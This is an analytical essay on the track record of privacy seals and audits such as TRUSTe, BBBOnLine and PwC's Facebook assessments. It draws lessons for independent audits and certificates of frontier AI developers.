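# Lessons from privacy certification schemes for third-party audits of AI developers

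## How certification works and why websites came to carry privacy seals

In privacy certification, a private body called a certifier examines how a company handles personal data and then publicly vouches for the company, usually by letting it display a mark called a seal or trust mark. Seals first appeared on American websites in 1997, when the United States had no general law on what website operators could do with visitors' data. Governments later gave certifiers a formal role in protecting children's data, in international data transfers and in European data protection law. These schemes have a mostly poor record, which is relevant to a newer kind of outside examination, the audit of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI).

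A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence. A safety framework is a document that such a developer writes to explain how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer's safety claims are true because, Brundage and colleagues argue, many of the relevant details are confidential and take expertise to interpret. In 2026, Illinois ordered yearly outside audits of the largest developers, and California set up a system for recognising auditors. That year, six companies also promised the White House that they would work with an "independent external auditor", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top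 tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gave the deadline as 31 December.

### The five roles

Certification starts with someone writing a standard, the list of things a company must do. The Online Privacy Alliance, a coalition of more than eighty online companies and trade associations, did much of this work for the early privacy seals. It published guidelines in June 1998, and the leading seal programs adapted them. A company applies for certification and usually pays. The certifier examines the company against the standard and decides whether it passes. If it does, the company displays the seal. The relying party is anyone who acts on the seal, such as a shopper who types in a card number, a business customer, an insurer, or a regulator deciding which companies to examine first.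 Relying parties need the seal because they seldom see the evidence behind it. Whoever supervises the certifier can approve, inspect or remove it.

One body may fill several of these roles, and in the early seal programs the companies under examination took part in most of them. Online companies wrote the guidelines through their alliance and paid the certifiers' fees. Certifiers could sell a general privacy seal without any agency's approval. *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online*, a report to Congress from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said only that the FTC might "at some point in the future" examine the seal programs and tell Congress whether they worked (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999).

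A certification scheme needs a settled standard first, because without one a certifier can only give an opinion. In early 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, interviewed experts on certification in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and cybersecurity. CDEI's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification is consistently one of the last parts of a field's governance to mature. The interviews also revealed two reasons why companies seek certificates. In aerospace or nuclear power, the law imposes requirements and companies need to prove that they meet them. Elsewhere certificates are voluntary, and companies want them to stand out from competitors. The website seals were voluntary, and their standard was still changing while certifiers were issuing them. TRUSTe, the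 first of the programs, adopted more comprehensive requirements in December 1998, but some of its members were still under the older terms in mid-1999.

### From application to revocation

BBBOnLine, a subsidiary of the Council of Better Business Bureaus, ran the second large program, and its rules covered every stage of certification. Applicants paid a yearly fee based on their size. According to Landesberg and Mazzarella, the fee in 1999 ranged from $150 for companies with sales under $1 million to $3,000 for those with sales above $2 billion. Applicants also had to post a privacy policy that met the program's principles, agree to monitoring and a dispute resolution procedure, and complete a "Compliance Assessment Questionnaire". Certification therefore relied heavily on the company's own answers. BBBOnLine had committed to third-party verification but had not yet introduced it in July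 1999, four months after the program's launch.

A company that passed could display the seal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better Business Bureau Promotes Net Privacy* (1998), the bureau planned to audit each site once a year and let visitors read the audit report by clicking on the seal. This periodic check is called recertification. Without it, a seal shows only that a company passed when the seal was awarded, and the company can change how it handles data the following week.

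Between checks, a certifier relies heavily on complaints. A visitor who believed a company had broken its own privacy policy could complain to BBBOnLine, whose dispute service followed seventeen pages of procedures and published its decisions. If BBBOnLine upheld the complaint and the company refused to fix the problem, BBBOnLine could suspend or revoke the company's seal, and it could refer the case to a federal agency. Referral matters because a private certifier cannot fine a company. It can only take away the seal, which does little harm to a company that no longer wants it.

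TRUSTe's rules were similar, though its tools were somewhat different. Staff monitored changes in members' privacy statements. They also used a technique called seeding, in which they tracked unique identifiers in a member's database to check whether the company removed people who had asked to come off its lists. Unlike a questionnaire, seeding tests what a company does rather than what it is willing to report. TRUSTe could also send in an outside auditing firm, but only if it already had reason to believe that a member was breaking the terms of its licence. Members had to answer reasonable inquiries from consumers within five days.

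### Self-declaration, certification, audit and accreditation

People who write about privacy certification schemes use the terminology loosely. The founders of TRUSTe, for instance, described an "accreditation procedure" for websites when they meant certification. Four practices need separate names to avoid this confusion.

- In a self-declaration, a company states that it meets a standard and nobody checks. Members of the Online Privacy Alliance agreed to adopt and post a privacy policy, but the Alliance neither monitored them nor punished those who failed to comply.
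- In certification, an outside body examines the company against a standard and vouches for it publicly, as BBBOnLine did when it granted a seal.
- An audit is an examination by an outside party that ends in a report, with or without a certificate. The Individual Reference Services Group, whose members sold information that identified or located individuals, required a yearly "assurance review" of each member and a public summary of the result.
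- Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier or auditor is itself competent and independent, and whoever grants it can withdraw it. Under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a scheme for international data transfers, governments decide which certifiers may operate.

These practices can be layered. For example, the American and Canadian institutes of accountants announced CPA WebTrust in September 1997. The institutes licensed qualifying accountants, who audited each participating website every quarter, and sites that passed received a seal. The arrangement resembled accreditation, although the licensing was done by professional bodies rather than a government.

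A certificate shows a relying party that a company passed, but not why or how narrowly. An audit report can give the reasons, but only if someone outside the company can read it. For example, according to *Many Failures*, a history of privacy self-regulation by the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, there is some evidence that members of the Individual Reference Services Group had reviews done. But the Group did not post the reports on its website, so nobody can now judge how good the reviews were.

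### An alternative to legislation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties organisation, launched TRUSTe in July 1996 under the name eTRUST, with a group of internet companies and two large accounting firms. CommerceNet, an industry consortium, joined that October. Blackburn, Fena and Wang, who came from the EFF, CommerceNet and the Boston Consulting Group, explained the plan in a paper in *Technology and Privacy Policy*, a collection from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US government on telecommunications policy.

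Their first concern was lost trade. In an October 1996 survey, lack of security and lack of privacy were the two most common barriers to buying and selling online. Encryption could protect a card number on its way to the seller, but privacy depends on what the seller does with the data afterwards, so somebody had to examine business practices as well as technology. The three also wrote that industry needed its own system partly "to obviate potential government regulatory intrusion in the electronic marketplace".

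eTRUST's plan had three marks: one for sites that visitors could use anonymously, one for sites that kept visitors' data to themselves, and one for sites that might pass data to third parties. A company that shared its customers' details could thus carry a mark as long as it disclosed this and followed the accompanying guidelines. Sponsors were to fund the scheme for the first two years, after which most of the money would come from the companies that licensed the marks. The founders saw that a certifier funded by industry would need independent monitoring to be believable, and they pointed to bodies that had managed it, including Underwriters Laboratories, which tests and certifies products, and the National Association of Securities Dealers. The comparison with the securities dealers made eTRUST look stronger than it was, because eTRUST had no statute behind it. The dealers' association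 worked under a federal statute, carried out on-site examinations of firms and had formal responsibility for regulating a market.

After a pilot, the program opened on 10 June 1997 under the name TRUSTe. It was a non-profit organisation, but TRUSTe listed its tax status on a later fact sheet as 501(c)(6), the American category for business leagues rather than charities.

Government pressure grew in 1998. In June, the FTC published a survey of more than 1,400 websites. In its general sample, 92% of sites collected personal information and 14% posted any notice of what they did with it. The FTC concluded that effective self-regulation had not taken hold. It asked Congress for a law on children's data, and Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) that October. The FTC did not yet ask for a law covering adults, but in July it gave Congress a model for a general law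 in case industry failed to regulate itself. The White House had issued a similar warning.

Pressure also came from the European Union, where a directive that took effect in October 1998 barred companies from sending personal data to countries with inadequate protection. The EU considered the United States one of them. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, described TRUSTe and BBBOnLine at the time as the industry's answer to Washington's calls for self-regulation. The Better Business Bureau had announced BBBOnLine on 22 June 1998, the same day the Online Privacy Alliance announced its guidelines. BBBOnLine's founding sponsors included AT&T, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Procter & Gamble and Visa, and the seal went live on 17 March 1999.

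The wish to avoid legislation appears to have been one reason companies backed privacy seals. The World Privacy Forum points out that several industry privacy groups of the period formed under threat of regulation and faded when the threat did. The Individual Reference Services Group, for example, appeared in 1997 at an FTC workshop and closed in 2001. This timing is suggestive but could have other explanations. The evidence is more direct for TRUSTe, whose founders stated in writing that they wanted to avoid legislation. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) likewise describes the founding companies as preferring private certification to threatened FTC rules. Companies also wanted customers to trust them. A seal could serve both purposes by looking credible, whether or not the examination behind it was strict.

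### What the FTC told Congress in 1999 and 2000

The FTC judged websites by four principles that governments had developed since the 1970s. Companies should give notice of what they collect, offer a choice about further uses, let people see and correct their data, and keep it secure. A fifth element was enforcement, a reliable way to punish companies that did not comply, and the seal programs were meant to provide it.

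In a July 1999 report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Congress that a law on online privacy was "not appropriate at this time". Landesberg and Mazzarella called the seal programs "an encouraging development" in the report, and the FTC went a little further in testimony that month, calling them "particularly promising". Edelman reads the report as an endorsement of private certifiers in place of comprehensive regulation. That is a fair account of its effect, but the FTC did not vouch for the quality of the seals. Landesberg and Mazzarella warned that it was too early to judge how well the programs would enforce anything, and that they covered only a handful of websites. They based their description of TRUSTe and BBBOnLine on the programs' own websites, documents and public statements. The commissioners split 3 to 1 on the report, and Sheila Anthony, who preferred legislation, dissented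 in part.

Ten months later the majority had changed its position. The Federal Trade Commission's *Privacy Online* (2000) reported staff surveys of a random sample of 335 busy websites and, separately, 91 of the 100 busiest. In the random sample, 88% of sites now had some privacy notice. Of those that collected identifying information, only 20% addressed all four principles even in part, and 41% met the basic standard for notice and choice. These figures measure what companies promised in their notices, and actual practice may have been worse. Most sites still had no seal. The FTC concluded that industry's efforts "alone have not been sufficient" and asked Congress for a law requiring all consumer-oriented commercial websites to follow the four principles, with an agency to write the detailed rules.

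Under the FTC's proposal, the seals would have continued on top of a legal minimum, so that companies outside every seal program would still have had duties. The commissioners approved the proposal 3 to 2 this time. Commissioner Orson Swindle objected in his dissent that the majority had reversed itself and had not weighed the costs of legislation against its supposed benefits. Congress did not pass the law, and the general website seals continued without the legal minimum that the FTC had come to think necessary.

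### Schemes with a government behind them

Other programs gained a basis in law. COPPA contains a safe harbor, a rule that treats a certified company as compliant or shields it from some liability. Industry groups may submit their own guidelines to the FTC for approval, and a website operator in an approved program may face that program's review and discipline instead of a formal FTC investigation.

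The US-EU Safe Harbor was a 2000 arrangement that let American companies receive personal data from the EU if they declared that they followed a set of privacy principles. Gellman (2000) noted in *Online privacy dispute resolution* that the EU accepted the seal programs' dispute procedures as part of the arrangement. The EU's highest court struck the arrangement down in 2015.

The Cross-Border Privacy Rules system, which Asia-Pacific governments endorsed in 2011, covers companies that move personal data between participating economies. Governments recognise certifiers, called accountability agents, which certify the companies.

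The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, provides for voluntary certificates of data protection compliance. A regulator or an accredited certifier issues them for at most three years at a time, and a company that holds one remains fully responsible for obeying the law.

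## What a seal tells the public, and why worse companies may seek it

All the schemes described so far depend on relying parties trusting certified companies more than uncertified ones, which makes sense only if certified companies are more likely to deserve trust. In 2006 Edelman, then a doctoral student in economics at Harvard, tested this for TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. He found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it.

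### When a seal is informative

Suppose a shopper gives a website some probability P(t) of being trustworthy before she notices a seal, s. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives her estimate afterwards:

P(t|s) = P(t) × P(s|t) / P(s)

Here P(s|t) is the share of trustworthy sites that carry the seal, and P(s) is the share of all sites that carry it. The seal gives her a reason for more trust only if P(t|s) is greater than P(t), which requires:

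P(s|t) > P(s)

The overall share P(s) is an average of P(s|t) and P(s|not t), the share of untrustworthy sites that carry the seal, weighted by how common each kind of site is. P(s|t) can exceed that average only if it exceeds the other share, which leaves a simple condition:

P(s|t) > P(s|not t)

Trustworthy companies must hold the seal more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman proved that this holds exactly when certified sites are trustworthy more often than uncertified sites, which is easier to test.

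A certifier can truthfully say that nearly all its members are trustworthy without giving shoppers any useful information. If 97.5% of all websites are trustworthy, a certifier that hands out seals at random will have about 97.5% trustworthy members, but a site with its seal will be no more likely to be trustworthy than a site without one.

The share of trustworthy and untrustworthy companies that hold a seal depends on how many apply as well as how many pass. Suppose every trustworthy applicant passes and half the untrustworthy applicants fail. If untrustworthy companies are three times as likely to apply, they will still be 1.5 times as likely to hold the seal. When checks are weak, worse companies tend to seek a certificate more often than better ones. An unknown or dubious website has a lot to gain from a mark that shoppers have seen on Microsoft's pages, and it risks little by applying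 if the certifier rarely rejects anyone. Economists call this problem adverse selection and have long worried about it in insurance, where bad drivers may want more cover than good drivers.

### Edelman's comparison of certified and uncertified sites

To test the condition, Edelman needed to know how websites actually behaved, which neither shoppers nor certifiers could easily see. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited websites and rated their safety. One system entered a different single-use email address into every sign-up form it found and counted the messages each address received. Another downloaded the programs a site offered, installed each on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Others looked for scams, excessive pop-ups, attempts to exploit security flaws and links to bad sites.

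Edelman matched these ratings with the certifiers' member lists and with a large American internet provider's list of the most visited websites, about 529,000 in all. The table gives his counts, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe-certified | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not TRUSTe-certified | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
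| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

TRUSTe had certified about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so the odds that a site was untrustworthy were about 2.2 times as high if it carried the seal. A shopper who knew these figures would have raised her estimate of the chance that a site was untrustworthy from 2.5% to 5.4% on seeing the seal. Still, about nineteen in twenty certified sites were trustworthy.

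This raw comparison can mislead because certified sites differ from other sites in many ways. Edelman therefore ran probit regressions, which estimate how each characteristic of a site shifts its probability of being trustworthy. The coefficient on TRUSTe certification was −0.356 with no controls, −0.302 with a control for popularity, and −0.276 with an added control for whether the address ended in .com, .org or something else. All three were statistically significant at the 0.1% level.

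A more serious worry was that TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites, and a site with downloads and sign-up forms can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a few static pages can. Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites that had forms or downloads. The coefficient shrank by about a third, to −0.187, and remained significant at the 5% level, so complexity seems to explain only part of the gap.

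Edelman also expected TRUSTe's membership to get worse over time, because a new seal has no reputation for bad companies to borrow. He recovered old member lists from the Internet Archive and looked up the members' current ratings. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was rated untrustworthy. The share was 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure is below 5.4% because it covers all members, including those not on the internet provider's list.) The 1998 result is weak evidence, since even at the 2006 rate a group of 28 would contain only about one bad site. The later rise is based on more untrustworthy sites, roughly 26 in 2000 and 53 in 2006. But Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and had to assume that sites' behaviour had not changed. The count may also have missed bad members that had closed by 2006, which would make the early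 years look better than they were.

BBBOnLine did better, though the evidence is weaker than Edelman's summary suggests. He found three untrustworthy sites among its 287 members, compared with about seven expected if members had been as risky as other sites. The difference was not statistically significant. Edelman wrote that the favourable result also held among complex sites, but his published table gives a negative coefficient for them (−0.439), which was also not significant. The data do not establish that BBBOnLine's members were safer than average, but they do suggest that its members were safer than TRUSTe's, because at TRUSTe's rate about fifteen of the 287 would have been untrustworthy.

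People in the industry told Edelman that BBBOnLine did better because it examined applicants more closely. An applicant had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. The Better Business Bureau also ran a "Reliability" seal, which had far more members and examined each less closely. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than privacy seal holders, which is consistent with the same explanation. However, closer examination was slow, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants.

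### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman announced his findings in a post, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, that named four untrustworthy sites from TRUSTe's January 2006 member list. He wrote that Direct Revenue and Webhancer made tracking or advertising software that reached people's computers without their consent. Maxmoolah offered "free" gifts, and an email address given to it received 485 messages a week. FunWebProducts installed a browser toolbar along with its smileys and screensavers.

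TRUSTe (2006) replied on 25 September that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before certification. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. Direct Revenue and Maxmoolah had by then left the program, and Webhancer would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme for downloads. TRUSTe said FunWebProducts had never held a seal and was on the member list because of a database error.

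A 12% failure rate is compatible with Edelman's result, because if enough bad companies apply, a certifier can reject many of them and still have a worse membership than the web at large. Nor can we tell from the rate whether the rejected companies were worse than the accepted ones. The claim that every member had to make changes is hard to evaluate because, as Edelman noted, TRUSTe did not report the changes even in general terms. They could have been anything from ending the sale of email addresses to rewording a paragraph of a privacy policy.

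The database error affects the numbers more. Edelman pointed out that TRUSTe's list also seemed to include six near-identical sites from the same owner, some for 17 months or longer. If all seven sites were among his fifty and none had really held a seal, the count would fall to 43 untrustworthy sites out of 917, or 4.7%. That is still nearly twice the rate for uncertified sites. An error in its public list of members is also an awkward defense for a certifier, since visitors need that list to check whether a seal is genuine.

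TRUSTe's best objection was that its website seal covered only what a company disclosed about personal data and what choices it offered. The seal's rules set no limit on how many emails a member could send or what software it could distribute, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests while obeying every rule. Edelman accepted that the two standards differed. He argued that users do not know the details of a seal's rules and treat the seal as a general sign of good business practice, so he measured what users care about.

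Carolyn Hodge, commenting under the reply on TRUSTe's behalf, wrote that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies and TRUSTe's was to make companies change. Such a program could do good by admitting bad companies and improving them. But its seal would then mark companies that were undergoing reform, and shoppers had no way of knowing that.

### Which conclusions survive

In 2006, websites with TRUSTe's seal were no safer to use than other websites, and were probably slightly less safe. That conclusion holds after applying the controls and correcting the database error. The study does not show that TRUSTe's members broke their own privacy policies more often than other companies, because SiteAdvisor did not test for that. It also does not show that certification made any company worse. Edelman saw only who ended up with a seal, so the study cannot separate the effect of many bad applicants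 from the effect of a lenient examination.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor was a for-profit company that offered its own judgments of websites, so it stood to gain from evidence that seals were unreliable. This conflict is a reason to be cautious about how SiteAdvisor set its thresholds. However, it applied the same automated tests to certified and uncertified sites, so being too harsh on all sites would not produce a gap between the two groups.

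Edelman also cites studies of the same question that used different measures. In one, Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. Their measure is closer to what a privacy seal is supposed to cover. Another study, of 34 well-known certified sites in 2001, found that seals mostly delivered what they promised. Perhaps well-known members behaved well and obscure ones did not.

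*Clubbing Seals*, a 2014 paper by Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, found a similar result for website security seals. It compared 2,238 sites that had seals with 2,238 sites of the same type and similar popularity that did not, using nine outward signs of good or bad security practice. Only three signs differed significantly, and on two of those the sites without seals did better. The researchers also built an online shop with up to twelve deliberate flaws and bought seals or took free trials from eight providers. The best provider found five of the flaws, and two providers found none. These were security scans, not privacy reviews, but the experiment directly measured how likely a bad site was to pass, which Edelman could only infer.

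### How a worthless seal can persist

TRUSTe had been operating for nearly a decade when Edelman did his study, even though a scheme with an uninformative seal should collapse once users learn to ignore the seal and companies therefore stop paying for it. It may have survived because its founding companies had regulatory motives for keeping it alive. In his working draft, Edelman also set out two simple models in which a poor seal survives because of the way users think.

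In the first model, users learn slowly. A certifier starts with a strict minimum quality, Q₁, and later drops to a laxer one, Q₂. Users who once saw good members update their beliefs gradually, giving a weight ρ to what they already thought and 1 − ρ to what they now observe. In period t they believe that the minimum quality is:

Q₁ρ^(t−1) + Q₂(1 − ρ^(t−1))

The seal stays credible until this belief falls below the lowest quality users will accept. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, the certifier lowers its standard from 0.8 to 0.2, and users insist on at least 0.5. If ρ is 0.5, the seal stays credible only through the second period. If ρ is 0.9, it stays credible through the seventh, and the certifier collects fees from weak companies in the meantime. A certifier that cares little about the distant future has more reason to lower its standard.

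It is plausible that people learn slowly about privacy seals, because someone who starts receiving junk mail can seldom tell which website passed on the address, let alone which seal that website carried. But in this model certified companies remain better on average than uncertified ones, because the certifier still rejects the very worst. For certified companies to be worse on average, some good companies must choose not to apply.

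Edelman's second model explains why they might. Some users are naive and believe that every certified company is trustworthy, while experienced users ignore the seal. A company gains from certification if:

n × π × p × r > c

Suppose a company has 100,000 visitors a year and earns $10 of profit on each sale. If 10% of its visitors are naive and a seal raises their probability of buying by one percentage point, the seal brings in $1,000 a year. Certification is profitable if it costs less than that, even if the seal carries no information.

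The company's reputation largely determines r. Shoppers already know whether they trust a household name, so a seal adds little to its sales, while an obscure company may gain a lot. The cost c includes the trouble of complying, which is greatest for companies with something to hide if the certifier is strict. A lax certifier removes this deterrent. New, naive users also kept coming online. The model takes users' beliefs as fixed, so it cannot predict how long such a market would last.

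### How people respond to seals

Both models assume that a seal changes at least some people's behavior. Field experiments give some support for this, though the effect varies a good deal with the setting.

Kai-Lung Hui, Hock Hai Teo and Sang-Yong Tom Lee worked with a market research firm in Singapore that invited university students to take a survey about mobile computing. The students did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers varied whether the website showed a privacy statement or a seal, how much it paid (1 to 9 Singapore dollars) and how many personal details it required (4 to 23). HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hui worked, reported that the predicted probability of a student disclosing the information was 90.33% with no assurance or payment and 96.94% with a privacy statement. Adding a seal to the statement raised it by only a couple of percentage points.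 The amount of information requested had a much larger effect, with the probability falling to 34.5% when students had to answer 13 or more items. Since about nine in ten were willing to disclose without any assurance, a seal had little room to increase disclosure.

Seals seem to matter more when people are about to spend money. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* (2013) analysed 9,098 shopping sessions from a randomised experiment on an online retailer's website and found strong evidence that showing a seal made a purchase more likely. A large seal provider with an interest in a positive result ran the experiment, but because assignment was random, differences between shoppers are unlikely to explain the effect. Özpolat and Jank, in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, found that seals worked best for small retailers and new shoppers, and that showing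 more than two could lower the chance of a purchase. The result for small retailers fits Edelman's second model, in which companies without a reputation gain the most from a seal.

These experiments show that people act on seals, but not that they understand them. *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which more than half of consumers wrongly assumed that the certifier approved of a company's business practices. That finding supports Edelman's decision to judge TRUSTe by a broader standard than its own rules.

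Lins and colleagues ran an online experiment with 757 participants to find out what makes people doubt a seal. Participants became more sceptical when they thought that a seal did not match the company's real quality, or that the certifier was incompetent, dishonest or biased. Sceptical participants were more likely to mistrust the company displaying the seal and felt less protected, partly because they suspected that the company was trying to manipulate them. The experiment measured beliefs, not purchases, so it does not show how much business a company would lose by displaying a discredited seal. But it suggests that a lax certifier can eventually harm its honest members too, since they display the same seal.

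### What this asks of an AI certificate

An AI certificate needs a stated scope, because people will otherwise read it as broadly as they read TRUSTe's seal. A reader commenting on TRUSTe's reply quoted its chief executive, Bob Lewin, as saying that an earlier complaint about RealNetworks, a maker of media software, fell outside the program because the company had collected the data through software rather than through its website. Few users of the software would have guessed that the seal didn't cover it. A certificate for a frontier developer might mean only that the company followed its own safety framework, but many people would take it to mean that its models are safe. The certificate itself should therefore list the models, risks and dates that the auditor examined, as well as what the auditor left out.

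Developers must also have a real chance of failing the audit. If the law requires every large developer to undergo one, as in Illinois, bad companies can no longer be over-represented among the applicants. The Bayes condition then depends only on whether auditors pass good developers more often than bad ones. There are too few frontier developers to check this by comparing failure rates, as Edelman did. The online shop that Van Goethem and colleagues built suggests an alternative. A supervisor could give auditors a test system, or a set of company records, with known defects and count how many they find. Auditors could also publish what they required each developer to change, which TRUSTe did not do.

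The public should also be able to tell an AI developer that has failed an audit from one that has not yet had one. When a website failed its scan and did not fix the problem in time, most of the security seal providers that Van Goethem and colleagues studied made the seal invisible, so visitors could not distinguish the site from one that had never bought a seal.

The readers of an AI certificate will often be better equipped to judge it than an online shopper would be. A regulator, an insurer or a large business customer can employ people who understand a technical report and can question the developer about it, so they need the audit report as well as the certificate. The public will mostly see only the certificate, and will depend on these expert readers to object when it means less than it seems to.

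## What is checked: the standard and the evidence

To rely on an audit report, an expert needs to know what standard the auditor applied and what evidence the auditor collected to decide whether the company met it. Either can be weak while the other is strong. An auditor might test every system a company owns and establish only that it keeps some trivial promises, or might apply a demanding standard and pass the company after reading only a document that the company wrote.

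*AI Certification*, a paper that applies management research on certification to AI, warns of two common failures that roughly match the distinction between the standard and the evidence. In the first, a company holds a certificate but does not do what the certificate stands for, which better evidence would reveal. In the second, companies follow a certification program's rules but the program still does not achieve its goals, which suggests that the rules are wrong.

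### What companies had to live up to

According to a report that Edelman cites, TRUSTe's program initially had no substantive requirements, and a site only needed to have a privacy policy. Datamation, a technology news site, reported that researchers had complained repeatedly since TRUSTe's founding that it charged up to $7,000 a year for a seal that showed only that a company had a privacy policy, not that the policy was good.

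TRUSTe's later rules required more, but some of them repeated duties that companies already had. Edelman points out that the first rule, which required members to let people unsubscribe from emails, duplicated the federal CAN-SPAM Act. Another rule required members to encrypt credit card numbers, which the card networks already demanded. A certifier can still do some good by checking whether companies obey existing law, because an agency like the FTC can investigate only a few of them. The benefit comes entirely from the checking, since customers learn nothing new from a company's promise to obey the law. Edelman also cites a theoretical result, consistent with TRUSTe's low standard, that under fairly general conditions certifiers prefer to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal level.

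A standard also has a scope. TRUSTe's website seal did not cover software, as the RealNetworks complaint showed, and the reader who raised that complaint said TRUSTe's site did not explain the exception anywhere. Datamation reported that TRUSTe's separate program for downloads was still in testing eleven months after its announcement.

Under Article 42 of the GDPR, certifiers in the EU can draft their own criteria, but a national data protection authority or the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, must approve them before use. This makes it harder for a certifier to attract customers with less demanding criteria, though it does not guarantee that the certifier will check closely whether a company meets them. Each certificate covers particular processing operations, such as a payroll service, rather than everything a company does.

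TRUSTe's experience with Gratis Internet, a marketing company that offered free iPods, shows why a better standard is not enough. After users complained in 2004, TRUSTe investigated Gratis and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later accused Gratis of selling 7.2 million people's contact details despite a privacy policy that prohibited it. Gratis denied this. If the accusation was correct, Gratis had broken the most basic rule of any privacy seal, that a company must follow its own policy, and TRUSTe had missed it.

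### How closely a certifier looks

Certifiers can collect evidence in several ways, which form a rough ladder. Suppose a standard requires employees to use strong passwords.

- **Reading documents:** The certifier finds a rule about strong passwords in the company's security policy.
- **Accepting management's statements:** A manager confirms in writing that the company enforces the rule.
- **Sampling records:** The certifier picks some accounts and looks at their settings.
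- **Testing systems:** The certifier tries to create an account with a weak password.
- **Continuous monitoring:** Software checks throughout the year and raises an alarm if any system starts to accept weak passwords.

The password example comes from a security expert quoted in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) on the difference between looking for a policy and trying to break it. Higher rungs usually cost more and depend less on the company's honesty and self-knowledge, but none is foolproof. A manager can be sincere but mistaken, and a sample can miss the one badly run system. Tests reveal nothing about the parts of a system they skip, a problem that New York's attorney general found in TRUSTe's scans of children's websites in 2017. Monitoring does not help if nobody responds to the alarms.

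It can be hard to tell from a report how far the auditor's checks went. For example, Google's assessor wrote that it had "independently tested each Google privacy control", but its test procedures included "inquiry", which in auditors' language can mean asking employees whether management's statements are true. Gray also describes a review that found Uber's data security program reasonably designed. The reviewers had read policies and interviewed employees, but a technical audit was outside their scope.

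### PricewaterhouseCoopers and Facebook

In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy, and the FTC's order became final in August 2012. The order required a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks and protect users' information. An independent assessor had to examine the program within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that auditors would make sure companies under such orders were "actually meeting the commitments" in their privacy policies.

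Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). An early assessment found that the program met or exceeded the order's requirements, according to *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. PwC had looked at samples of Facebook's data as well as written policies. Its April 2017 report, which covered the two years to February 2017, also concluded that the privacy controls were working. CPO Magazine reported that 30 of the report's 54 pages described how PwC had tested Facebook's practices.

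PwC's favourable findings about Facebook covered a period that included one of the best-known misuses of personal data. From 2014, the developer of a personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who took it and their Facebook friends, and passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook knew of the transfer by December 2015, when a newspaper reported it. PwC's 2017 report covered a period that had begun ten months earlier, but the published version did not flag the transfer. Courthouse News noted that the report appeared to support Facebook's claim that it had strengthened its controls on outside apps.

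It is unclear where the process failed because the public version of the audit report was redacted. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* pointed out that Facebook may not have told PwC about the transfer, or PwC may have known and not told the FTC. If Facebook kept quiet, PwC relied too heavily on what the company chose to disclose. If PwC knew and decided that the transfer did not affect its conclusion, the standard was probably too narrow.

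An analysis by Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, supports both concerns. Gray found that Google and Facebook had chosen a type of audit called an attestation, in which a company's management makes written statements about its own practices and the auditor gives an opinion on them. Management also selects the criteria for judging the company's policies and procedures. The result can be circular, with management asserting that its privacy program is reasonable and the auditor certifying that it is on the basis of that assertion. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar kind of certification to a high jump in which the company designs its own bar and the certifier confirms that the company jumped over it.

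Google's assessor applied a low standard. It checked seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy program, employees working on it and a process for assessing privacy risks. As evidence, it confirmed that Google had, for example, a public privacy policy, training for some employees and a form managers could fill in when a privacy problem arose. The redacted 2012 report ran to 22 pages and covered all of Google's products together. The American accountants' institute offered a detailed set of privacy criteria, but Google and Facebook both used their own checklists. The order required Facebook's assessor, PwC, to explain why the company's controls suited its size and the sensitivity of its data. PwC mostly repeated the order's wording and said that Facebook's management had developed the criteria.

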